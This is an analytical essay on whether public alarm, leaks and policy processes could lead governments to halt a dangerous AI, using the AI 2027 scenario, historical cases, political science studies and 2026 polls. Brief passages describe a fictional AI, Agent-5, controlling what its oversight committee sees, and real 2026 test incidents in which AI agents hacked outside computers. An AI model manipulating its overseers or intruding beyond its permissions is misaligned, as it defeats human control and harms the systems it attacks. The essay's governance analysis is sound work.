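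Protesters in Europe may have supplied one of the proposals. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles there if the Soviet Union removed its own, an idea known as the "zero option". A State Department official, Richard Burt, joked to an activist that the government had taken it from the protesters' banners, according to History News Network. The administration meant the offer to weaken the protests, but a treaty signed in December 1987 eliminated both countries' missiles of this type.

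Others credit Reagan's military build-up. In an essay for ZNetwork, a writer who had supported the freeze recalls hearing George Bush say that the Russians "couldn't keep up" and that the Cold War would have continued if the government had listened to the "freezers". Reagan had also disliked nuclear weapons long before the movement began, and the Soviet economy was in serious trouble by the time Gorbachev took over.

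The freeze campaign probably changed what Reagan said and made negotiation more attractive to him. The treaties are harder to credit to the campaign, because it had shrunk by the time he signed them and they depended on a new Soviet leader. Even by Wittner's account, the two countries didn't stop testing and developing new weapons until the early 1990s, about ten years after the rally.

### Snowden's disclosures

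In AI 2027, the public learns about Agent-4 from a leaked memo. One version of the objection is that such a leak would be enough to halt the AI, because OpenBrain can take these risks only in secret. Edward Snowden's leak is a useful test of this claim because it exposed a secret programme that the government believed was vital to national security.

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret court order that Snowden had copied while working as an NSA contractor. It required the phone company Verizon to give the agency records every day of who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The government soon confirmed that the programme existed, so critics had much firmer evidence than OpenBrain's safety team has about Agent-4.

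In July the House voted 217 to 205 against cutting off funding for the collection of these records. In January 2014 President Obama said he would end the programme in its existing form. The same month, an independent government board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Even so, a reform bill fell two votes short of the 60 it needed to advance in the Senate that November.

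In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the law behind the programme had never authorized it, and the same law was due to expire on 1 June. The programme's supporters could previously preserve it by blocking a vote, but now they needed Congress to act. Obama signed the USA Freedom Act on 2 June, and bulk collection ended on 29 November 2015, 907 days after the first story.

The government gave up fairly little. Phone companies still had the records, and the NSA could search them with a court's approval. Congress kept Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a more valuable power that Snowden had also exposed. It lets agencies intercept the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their messages to Americans. Congress renewed it in 2018 and again in 2024, when a proposal to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House in a 212-212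 tie. The agencies have nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), and legislators from both parties have sought a warrant requirement for almost two decades.

In April 2026, some 20 Republicans joined most Democrats to block a long renewal of Section 702, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (2026). Congress passed two short extensions, but on 11 June the House failed to pass another and the power was about to lapse, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). A lapse might not have ended the surveillance immediately, because a court approves it for a year at a time and officials have argued that these approvals outlast the law.

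This was 13 years after Snowden's leak, and opponents were also angry about later abuses, such as improper FBI searches connected with the 2020 racial justice protests. They could threaten the programme mainly because the law had an expiry date, whereas an AI company doesn't need Congress to renew its permission to use a model.

### The Facebook Files

The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing the Facebook Files on 13 September 2021, using documents that a former product manager, Frances Haugen, had copied. In internal research by Facebook, which owns Instagram, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that the studies were small and that many teenagers found the app helpful.

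Two weeks after the first story, Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13. Haugen testified before a Senate subcommittee on 5 October, and senators from both parties promised to act. In February 2022, two of them introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable steps to protect children from certain harms. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it before that Congress ended.

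Congress has since passed a narrower law on intimate images posted without consent, and more than 40 states have sued the company, now called Meta. In December 2025, Australia went further and barred children under 16 from having accounts on the main platforms. Meta still grew, from about 2.8 billion people using at least one of its apps each day in late 2021 to about 3.5 billion in late 2025.

Congress acted faster against a foreign company. In April 2024 it required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, seven weeks after legislators introduced the bill. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing the law. Fear of China can evidently make it easier to pass a law against a Chinese technology, but OpenBrain is an American company.

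The two leaks support AI 2027's account of a leak's early effects. In both cases, Congress demanded answers within weeks but had passed no law 91 days after the first story. In AI 2027's race ending, at most 91 days pass between the leak and the end of 2027. The only thing anyone had stopped by that point was the children's version of Instagram, which had no users yet. But neither leak suggested that millions of people might soon die, and legislators might act much faster if they believed that.

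### Comparing the nine cases

The table compares these four cases with the five earlier ones and with October 2027 in *AI 2027*. Nuclear power has two rows because Germany and the United States responded so differently.

| Case | Identifiable victims | Available substitutes | Rivalry between states | Single authority able to act | Prepared policy | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 dead | Other airliners | Little | Yes, each country's regulator | Yes, power to ground aircraft | 135 days from the first crash, 3 from the second |
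| Nuclear power, Germany | None in Germany | Coal, gas, renewables, imports | None | Largely, federal government working with states | Yes, earlier phase-out plan | 4 days for the first reactors, 12 years for the last |
| US supersonic airliner | People under the test booms | Ordinary jets | Prestige and trade | Yes, Congress through funding | Yes, refuse the money | 4 years |
| Bulk phone records | Few known individuals | Searches of phone companies' records | Little | Yes, Congress | Yes, reform bill from late 2013 | About 2.5 years |
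| Thalidomide (US drug law) | About 10,000 babies, few of them American | Other sedatives | None | Congress and the President | Yes, Kefauver's bill | 87 days, for a rule on later drugs |
| GM crops, EU | None | Conventional crops | Trade dispute | No, but a few governments could block approvals | Partly, existing approval process | About 2 years, for new approvals only |
| Nuclear testing | Islanders, a fishing crew | Underground tests | Military | No | Yes, partial ban proposed from 1959 | 4.7 years to the moratorium, 9.6 to the treaty |
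| Nuclear freeze | None | Existing arsenals | Military | No | Yes, Forsberg's proposal | No negotiated freeze |
| Nuclear power, US | No proven deaths | Coal | Little | Yes, Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No shutdown plan | No general shutdown |
| Facebook Files | Teenagers | Similar apps | Little | Congress, or the company itself | No agreed bill in 2021 | 14 days for an unreleased app, no broad federal law |
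| AI 2027, October | None from Agent-4 | Agent-3, much slower | Military | Yes, the Oversight Committee | Emergency shutdown system, no rule for using it | No halt in the race ending, under a month in the slowdown ending |

Governments fully stopped what people objected to in the first four rows, although the MAX later flew again. In each case, somebody had the power to stop it and people had a tolerable substitute. Airlines could use other aircraft, and the NSA could still search the phone companies' records. These conditions made a halt possible but not likely. American regulators could also have closed nuclear plants after Three Mile Island, and utilities could have burned more coal instead.

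Replacing the part of an activity that alarms the public can also help the rest continue. Underground testing allowed the superpowers to stop atmospheric nuclear tests while still developing new weapons. Similarly, a company that replaces a suspect AI with another that does the same research may stop one system without slowing the AI race.

Whether a technology had identifiable victims doesn't explain whether it was stopped. The supersonic airliner and the phone records programme were stopped although they had killed nobody, while American nuclear tests continued after fallout from Castle Bravo poisoned a fishing crew. Deaths may have more effect on how quickly decisions are made, since the MAX crashes and the thalidomide birth defects led to two of the quickest. But regulators didn't ground the MAX after its first crash, which killed 189 people.

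Military rivalry is the feature that most clearly counts against a halt. The superpowers limited nuclear tests in 1963 and later reduced their arsenals, but they stopped testing altogether only as the Cold War ended. The testing and freeze cases involve the same two countries in the same conflict, so they provide less evidence than two independent cases would. Congress gave up the supersonic airliner despite foreign competition, but few people thought Concorde threatened the country's survival.

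A prepared policy seems to help officials who already want to act. German ministers could use a clause in an existing law, and Congress could strengthen a drug bill that Kefauver had spent years on. The freeze campaign had a simple proposal and 72 percent support, but it couldn't make an unwilling President negotiate.

The default outcome when people can't agree may matter as much as any column in the table. Opponents of the supersonic airliner only had to defeat a spending bill. European governments only had to withhold approval for new crops, and critics of bulk phone records collection gained their advantage when the law was about to expire. Supporters of the freeze and of the Kids Online Safety Act had to pass new measures in both chambers of Congress, and failed.

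OpenBrain's contract could have applied the same principle by requiring seven of the ten committee members to approve continued use. The 6–4 vote in the race ending would then have stopped Agent-4.

### Where AI 2027 fits

In *AI 2027*, a halt is easier in some ways than it was for most of these technologies. Ten people can order it without a new law, they can go back to Agent-3, and Agent-4 runs in data centres that the company controls. Officials using powers they already had made the quickest decisions in the table, on the German reactors and after the second MAX crash. The speed of the slowdown ending is therefore believable, even though its leak, vote and shutdown all happen within a month.

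The reasons for continuing in AI 2027 look more like those in the nuclear weapons cases. Officials fear a military rival, and Agent-4 hasn't visibly hurt anyone. The evidence against it is also weaker than the evidence about fallout was by the late 1950s. According to the scenario's summary, the company and Defense Department officials who make the decision would also lose a lot of power by slowing down. Aviation regulators gave up no comparable power when they grounded the MAX. Kennedy's military leaders did have something to lose, and he had to promise them underground tests. The OpenBrain chief executive proposes a similar compromise, with more monitoring but almost the same speed.

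The test ban also suggests what the United States and China might agree on. In August 2027 American diplomats in the scenario note that large data centres are hard to miss and that nuclear treaties could provide a starting point. The two countries might therefore manage to limit the construction of new data centres, which satellites can see. An AI's activity inside an existing data centre is more like an underground test, and inspectors would probably have to go in to check it. Internal deployment, which is the most dangerous part in this scenario, would be the hardest to cover.

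Nine cases are too few to show how much each feature matters. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no example. Several entries in the table are also debatable. For example, Congress counts as a single authority, although its two chambers often disagree and the President can veto a bill. Hindsight makes the comparison less reliable too. People remember controversies that ended in a famous decision or failure, but nobody keeps a list of the frightening news stories that the public forgot within a month. It is also easy to call a policy "prepared" once somebody has used it.

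None of these technologies could choose to influence how people responded to it. Facebook came closest, because many people read the news there. In September 2021 the *New York Times* reported that Mark Zuckerberg had approved a plan to show users favourable stories about the company in their feeds. But Facebook's employees made that plan, and other employees could leak it. In AI 2027, Agent-5 decides what the Oversight Committee sees, and no employee knows enough to expose it. The older cases are therefore a better guide to the vote in October, before Agent-5 arrives, than to anything the committee might try in November.

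## Statistical studies of disasters, public opinion and policy change

Some political scientists avoid relying on famous cases by collecting every event of one kind, such as every mass shooting in the United States over 25 years, and checking what legislators did after each one. Their studies mostly concern ordinary American lawmaking, not decisions to halt a technology, but they give a rough idea of how often public alarm leads to new laws.

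### Theories of why attention leads to action

The political scientist John Kingdon proposed the best-known theory in 1984, and DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) summarize it in *During Disaster*. Kingdon thought governments were most likely to adopt a new policy when three things coincided:

- a problem that officials have noticed;
- a proposal that specialists have already worked out;
- political will, which depends on who holds power, what interest groups want and what officials think the public wants.

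John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a moment when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and political will come together. A disaster can draw attention to a problem, but it can't supply the proposal or the political will. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the leaked memo describes both the problem and a proposal, but political will is missing.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely. Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly in the 1990s so that researchers could measure such events. In his definition, the event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals possible harm, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. A leaked memo about a dangerous AI could meet most of these conditions, since the harm only has to be possible. But OpenBrain's managers read the memo before the public did, so they had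 time to prepare a reply. This would be common with internal deployment, because a company usually learns of its AI's misbehaviour first.

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examines natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and interest groups often tried to widen or contain that debate. The events were less certain to lead to new policy. According to DeLeo and colleagues, a single event tends not to open a policy window, and windows open more often after people have experienced the same problem several times. This gives some support to the view that AI incidents could have a cumulative effect. DeLeo and colleagues also warn that a new law doesn't prove that a government has learned anything, because many laws passed after disasters only give more money to existing programmes.

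Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about how long the public would stay interested. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Experts know about a problem, but the public takes little notice.
2. An event alarms the public, and people are eager to solve the problem.
3. People realize how much a solution would cost.
4. Interest gradually fades.
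5. The issue gets only occasional attention, though programmes that began earlier may continue.

A halt to AI could reach the third stage very quickly. In AI 2027, people know before the leak that the stock market depends on AI and that China is close behind, so opponents of a halt can point out its downsides from the first day.

Downs based his cycle on observation and did not test it statistically. Peters and Hogwood (1985) later compared public concern with the activity of US federal organizations in different policy areas. Activity peaked either when public concern was highest or just afterwards. Governments therefore seem to respond while people still care, but organizational activity, such as setting up the White House's new Oversight Committee, can fall far short of a halt.

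Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones have tried to explain why policy often stays the same even when an issue gets plenty of attention. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), they use the term "policy monopoly" for an arrangement that controls how people define an issue and who can take part in decisions about it. Policy can stay the same for many years and then change quickly when the monopoly breaks down. In AI 2027, OpenBrain and the White House have something like a policy monopoly, because they treat AI as a race with China and choose who sits on the committee.

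### What state legislatures do after mass shootings

Mass shootings are useful for testing these theories because they are sudden and widely covered in the news, and their timing has little to do with what legislators were already planning. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all 50 states between 1990 and 2014. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a state's gun legislation after a mass shooting with changes in other states over the same period. This removes nationwide trends.

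A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in a state by about 15 percent in the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each death in a mass shooting had roughly as much effect on the number of bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides, though this estimate is imprecise. An extra hour of gun coverage on the national evening news was associated with 13 percent more bills, but the deadliest shootings also got the most coverage, so the effect of the coverage is hard to isolate.

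However, only about one in six of the bills in the data became law, and shootings had no statistically significant effect on the number of laws that tightened gun control. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws that loosened gun control rose by 115 percent after a shooting. Florida, for example, allowed teachers to carry guns in class after a shooting at a high school there. Legislators who already believed that armed citizens prevent crime saw the shooting as further evidence for their view.

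There are two reasons to be careful with the result about tightening. First, the researchers paid people to classify each law from a summary, and the two people who read each summary agreed only 52 percent of the time, which left 37 percent of the laws for this part of the analysis. Second, Luca and colleagues found that shootings with ten or more deaths did lead to more laws tightening gun control, under both parties. But that finding rests on just 11 cases, each covering one state in one year, so it only hints that very large shocks work differently.

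Chen and Kappelman (2026), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, examined whether individual legislators change their votes after a mass shooting in their district. They used votes on gun bills from 2011 to 2022 to score 14,585 state legislators on their support for gun control. They then compared 90 legislators whose districts had a mass shooting (53 shootings in all) with legislators whose districts had none.

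The average change was 0.024 points on a scale where the standard deviation, a measure of how widely legislators differ, was 0.732. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.105 to 0.152, so the data are hard to reconcile with an average shift of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction. There was also no detectable change after school shootings or shootings with at least nine deaths. The affected districts did not later elect legislators with different views on guns.

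The shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut shows how misleading a single story can be. John McKinney, the Republican senator who represented the area, helped pass a strict gun law in 2013, and reporters treated this as a response to the 26 murders at the school. A score based on his votes had moved a long way towards gun control since 2011, but almost all of that change already appeared in his 2012 score, and the shooting took place on 14 December that year. The score measures only votes, so it would miss any extra effort he put into negotiating the law.

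The two studies are more consistent than they first appear. A shooting puts guns on the agenda, and the party in control then passes more of what it already wanted, even if no legislator changes their mind. If AI policy works the same way, a warning shot would help people who want a halt mainly where they already hold power. Elsewhere it might lead to more defence spending or whatever else the majority had been planning.

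### Party discipline

Using national surveys from 1987 to 2018, Frey and Kirk found in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions* that most mass shootings increased support for stricter gun permits only among Democrats, but school shootings increased support for gun legislation in both parties. Legislators still didn't change their votes after school shootings, so something other than public opinion seems to have stopped them.

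Chen and Kappelman interviewed five California legislators whose districts had suffered mass shootings. One Democrat wanted to "use the moment" to give the victims' deaths some meaning. Another said that advocates lose their chance if they don't act straight after a tragedy, while the public is paying attention. But a Republican said the party had warned that every tweet about gun control would add a million dollars to the cost of defending the legislator's seat at the next election.

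The researchers couldn't confirm this threat, but they found no tweet from the legislator about a gun policy proposal until 181 days after the shooting. Five interviews in the state where the parties differ most on guns can't establish how common such threats are, but they do show how a politician could be sincerely shaken by an event and still vote as before.

A warning shot from AI might meet less of this kind of resistance if it came before the parties took opposite sides on AI, but they can take sides quickly. In the AI 2027 scenario, most of the legislators who want to stop AI already belong to the opposition party by the time of the leak, which gives the President's party a reason to defend the project.

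### Does policy follow majority opinion?

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated support among middle-income Americans and among affluent Americans at the 90th income percentile. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

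Taken alone, the opinions of average citizens predicted policy quite well. But average and affluent people often wanted the same things, and once the model also included affluent people and interest groups, the estimated influence of average citizens fell almost to zero. The table shows the chance that a proposal succeeds when one group's support changes and the other two stay neutral. Low support means that one person in five is in favour, or that five interest groups are strongly opposed. High support means that four people in five are in favour, or that five interest groups are strongly in favour.

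| Group | Low support | High support |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | About 30% | About 30% |
| Affluent citizens | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

Other political scientists dispute this result. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to show that this kind of model tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens, partly because their opinions are so close to those of the affluent. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Peter Enns (2015) pointed out that the proposals most popular with the middle are usually also the most popular with the affluent, so policy ends up roughly where it would if politicians listened only to the middle. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The affluent got their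 way on those only slightly more often than the middle, 53 percent of the time compared with 47 percent.

These criticisms don't affect another of Gilens and Page's findings, which matters more to whether the public could get an AI halted. When at least 80 percent of the public wanted a policy change, they got it only about 43 percent of the time, and a narrow majority got it about 30 percent of the time. American government has many points at which opponents can block a proposal, and interest groups mostly use them to prevent change. Among proposals on which at least one group took a position, most groups were opposed in 55 percent of cases and in favour in 36 percent. This bias against change helps an AI company that is already running its model.

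Politicians seem to pay more attention to public opinion on salient issues. In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, Paul Burstein (2003) reviewed earlier research and concluded that opinion has more influence when an issue matters more to people. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) compared 39 state policies with local opinion. Policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, but it followed opinion more closely on salient issues.

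After an alarming event, the salience of the issue would probably help a campaign to halt an AI. But it wouldn't guarantee success, because the 43 percent figure already comes from issues that pollsters thought important enough to ask about. Guns are among the most salient issues in American politics, and 92 percent of adults supported background checks for all gun sales in 2022, but Congress still hasn't required them.

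### How far the results apply to an AI emergency

These studies measure average effects in ordinary politics, so they are most relevant to AI incidents that cause limited harm and lead to proposals for new laws. After such incidents, the best guess is that legislators would propose many bills but pass few binding laws, and that those would take months or years. Most state legislatures can't act on a shooting until their next session, and the Texas legislature normally meets only every other year. AI 2027's race ending leaves at most three months to respond.

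A disaster that killed thousands of people would be far deadlier than any shooting in either study, the worst of which killed 60. Luca and colleagues estimate that each additional death increases the number of gun bills by 2.3 percent, but at that rate 1,000 deaths would multiply the number of bills by billions. The estimate applies to small differences between shootings and can't be used to predict the response to a catastrophe. Politicians who ignore many local tragedies might still respond to an event that makes them fear for their own families.

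Both gun studies would also miss much of a national response, and an AI warning shot would probably alarm the entire country at once. Luca and colleagues compare states with one another, so they would find no effect from a shooting that changed laws in every state. Chen and Kappelman use relative scores, which they rescale separately for each state and year. If a whole legislature moved towards gun control together, most of the movement would vanish from the scores.

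Decisions inside the executive branch are even harder to study than legislators' public votes, because nobody can build a complete record of what a president and a few advisers decide in secret. AI 2027's Oversight Committee can act without Congress, so it doesn't face the obstacles that defeat most gun bills. It also has little reason to fear voters if they never learn how its members voted.

Some research on disaster relief suggests that public attention can influence quick decisions by the executive. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found that the American government was less likely to send aid after a foreign disaster if other big news, such as the Olympics, kept the disaster off television. But a president gives up very little by sending aid and could give up a great deal by halting the country's leading AI.

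Officials can also adjust their timing instead of their policy. Ruben Durante and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2018), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, found that Israeli military attacks on Palestinians were more likely just before days when American news would predictably be dominated by other events. A government that wanted to keep using an unpopular AI could time its decision in the same way, but it wouldn't need to if the decision was secret and the AI ran only inside the company.

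## What surveys of the public and of forecasters show

Politicians follow public opinion more closely on issues the public cares more about. Pollsters asked Americans about AI many times in 2026, but they mostly asked which side people take, and much less often how AI compares with other worries.

Public opinion is hostile to AI. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Someone can hold both views without wanting any AI switched off, so the polls that ask about stopping AI are more useful here.

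### Stop, pause or slow down

Support for stopping AI development ranges from under a third to over two-thirds, depending on the question. The highest figures come from campaigners. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence. More than two-thirds agreed with the proposal, according to Common Dreams, a left-wing news site.

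Support for a pause is lower when people have to choose between it and something else they might want. The polling firm Public First surveyed people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. It asked them whether AI was already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because of the large benefits. The Ukrainian outlet IRTAFAX (2026) reports that the firm questioned more than 2,000 people in each country, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Across the six countries, 45.1 to 50.8 percent chose a pause and 30.6 to 39.8 percent chose to continue.

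Support for a pause passed 50 percent only in Britain, and by less than the margin of error. In the other five countries, a pause was the more popular choice, but fewer than half of people chose it. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the American figures as 48 percent for a pause, 31 percent for continuing and 22 percent who didn't know. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24 nevertheless describes the results from the six countries as a majority in favour of a pause.

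Fewer people support a halt to AI development when they can choose a slowdown instead. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) gave Americans four options. Thirty percent wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

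| Pollster | What people were considering | Support for a stop or pause in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | A pause until a regulator sets rules, and a ban on superintelligence | More than two-thirds |
| Future of Life Institute | An immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds |
| Public First for Politico | A pause, or continuing for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | A stop until safety can be evaluated, a slowdown, or one of two other options | 30% |

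These pollsters used different samples, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. But a similar effect appears within one survey, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative was safety standards. People who want something done about AI often accept the milder measure, so a compromise like the one OpenBrain's chief executive offers in *AI 2027* could satisfy much of the public.

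None of these questions describes the decision in AI 2027, which is whether to switch off one system that its own developers suspect. A pause on all AI development is a much bigger step. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and some of those respondents presumably oppose a general pause. Support for halting a particular AI after a frightening memo could therefore be well above 48 percent.

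### What people are afraid of

Many people already tell pollsters that AI could kill everyone. Across the six countries in the Politico poll, 55 to 65 percent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Seventeen percent of Americans thought it almost certainly would. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

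When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. After an ambiguous incident, many Americans would therefore probably look for a human culprit before they blamed the AI's goals.

People also dislike AI for reasons unrelated to takeover. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,320 American adults from 16 June to 19 July. In it, 69 percent expected AI to harm privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61 percent expected harm to children's safety online, and 58 percent expected harm to employment. A government could respond to all three worries without stopping any AI.

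Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank that favours new technology, told Politico that fear of AI has grown faster than experience of it. He noted that in every country surveyed except Spain, at least a third of people had rarely or never used AI, and he expects more people to gain experience with it. If he is right, some of the present hostility will disappear as they do.

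Annenberg's figures support only part of this. In the June to July survey, 54 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. But 63 percent of heavy users still thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, not far below the 71 percent of non-users, and 60 percent of heavy users opposed new data centres in their area. Some non-users may also avoid AI because they already dislike it, so using it more might not change their minds.

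### Hostility and salience in AI 2027

Several survey questions from 2026 are close enough to compare with the approval rating that AI 2027 gives its fictional company, OpenBrain.

| Question | Favourable | Unfavourable | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: approval of OpenBrain, July 2027 | 25% | 60% | −35 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% | 74% | −50 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: AI's effect on the US over ten years | 18% | 39% | −21 |
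| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI's effect on people's daily lives | 34% | 53% | −19 |

People can distrust a chief executive while liking the company's chatbot, so the −50 probably overstates how badly they would rate the company. The other two questions are about the technology, not any company. Still, Americans in 2026 seem roughly as hostile as AI 2027 predicted they would be in 2027. That level of hostility now looks ordinary, and it arose without a leaked memo about a rogue AI.

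The scenario's other figure, the 20 percent who name AI as the country's most important problem after the leak, is harder to compare. Gallup (2026) asks people to name that problem in their own words, so someone who thinks AI is dangerous but worries more about rent will name rent instead.

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, by the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, reports a survey of 8,559 people from 22 to 25 January 2026. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. The ranking can't be converted into a Gallup percentage because it doesn't show how many people put AI first. But an issue in 29th place is unlikely to decide many votes.

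That ranking predates the summer's hacking incidents and the public warnings from AI company leaders in September, and AI has probably risen in it since. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in major political races as the November midterm elections approached. The dispute over data centres may have drawn more attention to AI without making people think more about misalignment, because people also object to the data centres' noise, electricity use and effect on their bills.

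How strongly people feel is another clue, though strong feelings about a subject don't necessarily make it a priority. The share of Americans who strongly oppose new data centres in their area rose from 31 to 44 percent between Annenberg's two surveys. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share who feel angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. Angry people are more likely to protest or call a legislator than people who only think AI is moving too fast.

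### Whether the July incidents changed opinion

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents had broken into the computers of outside organizations during tests. If warning shots turn people against AI, opinion of it should have worsened afterwards. The only fair way to check is to compare answers to the same question, asked by the same pollster before and after July.

Comparing results from different pollsters is an unreliable way to track public concern about the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent thought so in February. In a YouGov (2026) poll from 9 to 11 May, 71 percent said something similar, and AP-NORC found 64 percent in September. The questions were worded differently, and 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while nearly all of AP-NORC's chose one of its three answers.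 Ignoring these differences, someone could use the September figure to claim either that concern had barely changed since February or that it had fallen sharply since May.

Quinnipiac did repeat a question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent expected more harm in March, up 11 points from April 2025. That increase came before the incidents. In September the figure was 53 percent. *Public anxiety surges as AI integration outpaces trust* gives the March poll's margin of error as 3.3 points, so the two-point fall is probably sampling error.

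This is the best test available, but it might miss a real change. Someone could read about AI agents attacking a company and become much more worried about the future but still expect no harm in their own daily life. A question about autonomous agents would be more likely to detect that worry, and Quinnipiac would need to repeat its September question to show a trend.

The other repeated surveys can't show how much opinion changed in July. Annenberg's second wave ended on 19 July, when news of the incidents was only starting to come out. Between its two waves, opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 17. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points, and the share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell slightly, but both changes could easily be chance. Rutgers' measure of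 anger covers nearly two years, and the increase could have happened at any time in that period. According to Gallup (2026), the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36 percent in 2025 to 47 percent in 2026, but Gallup has only one reading a year.

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing concern in September, during a week of public warnings about AI. Those warnings came two months after the hacking incidents, and many came from people inside the industry. They may have raised concern more than the hacking did, because a company's own staff explained why people should be afraid.

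Americans turned against AI gradually, mostly before July, and no repeated survey question shows a sudden shift afterwards. This is some evidence that a single warning shot won't transform public opinion. It is weaker evidence about an event that kills people, because these incidents killed nobody.

### Parties and the fear of falling behind

Republicans are less worried than Democrats, but many of them still want AI restrained.

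| Question | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, 29 May to 1 June) | 71% | 66% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June to July) | 80% | 58% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg, June to July) | 69% | 54% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | About 75% | About 50% |
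| AI development should pause (Politico, September) | 58% | 44% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans on the pace of AI was five points in the YouGov poll and about 25 in the AP-NORC one. Republicans may have become less worried as President Trump argued against a slowdown, but comparing polls from two different pollsters can't establish that. Party positions can change. In late 2024, according to Rutgers, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, but Democrats have since become the more worried party.

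In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, and 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on the issue. A politician from either party could therefore gain from opposing AI companies. But voters who distrust both parties equally have no obvious way to punish either one for keeping a dangerous AI in use.

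The American public seems less afraid of falling behind China than the decision-makers in AI 2027 are. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults thought it was highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, while eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control. In a Fox News poll of about 1,000 registered voters in December 2025, about eight in ten preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

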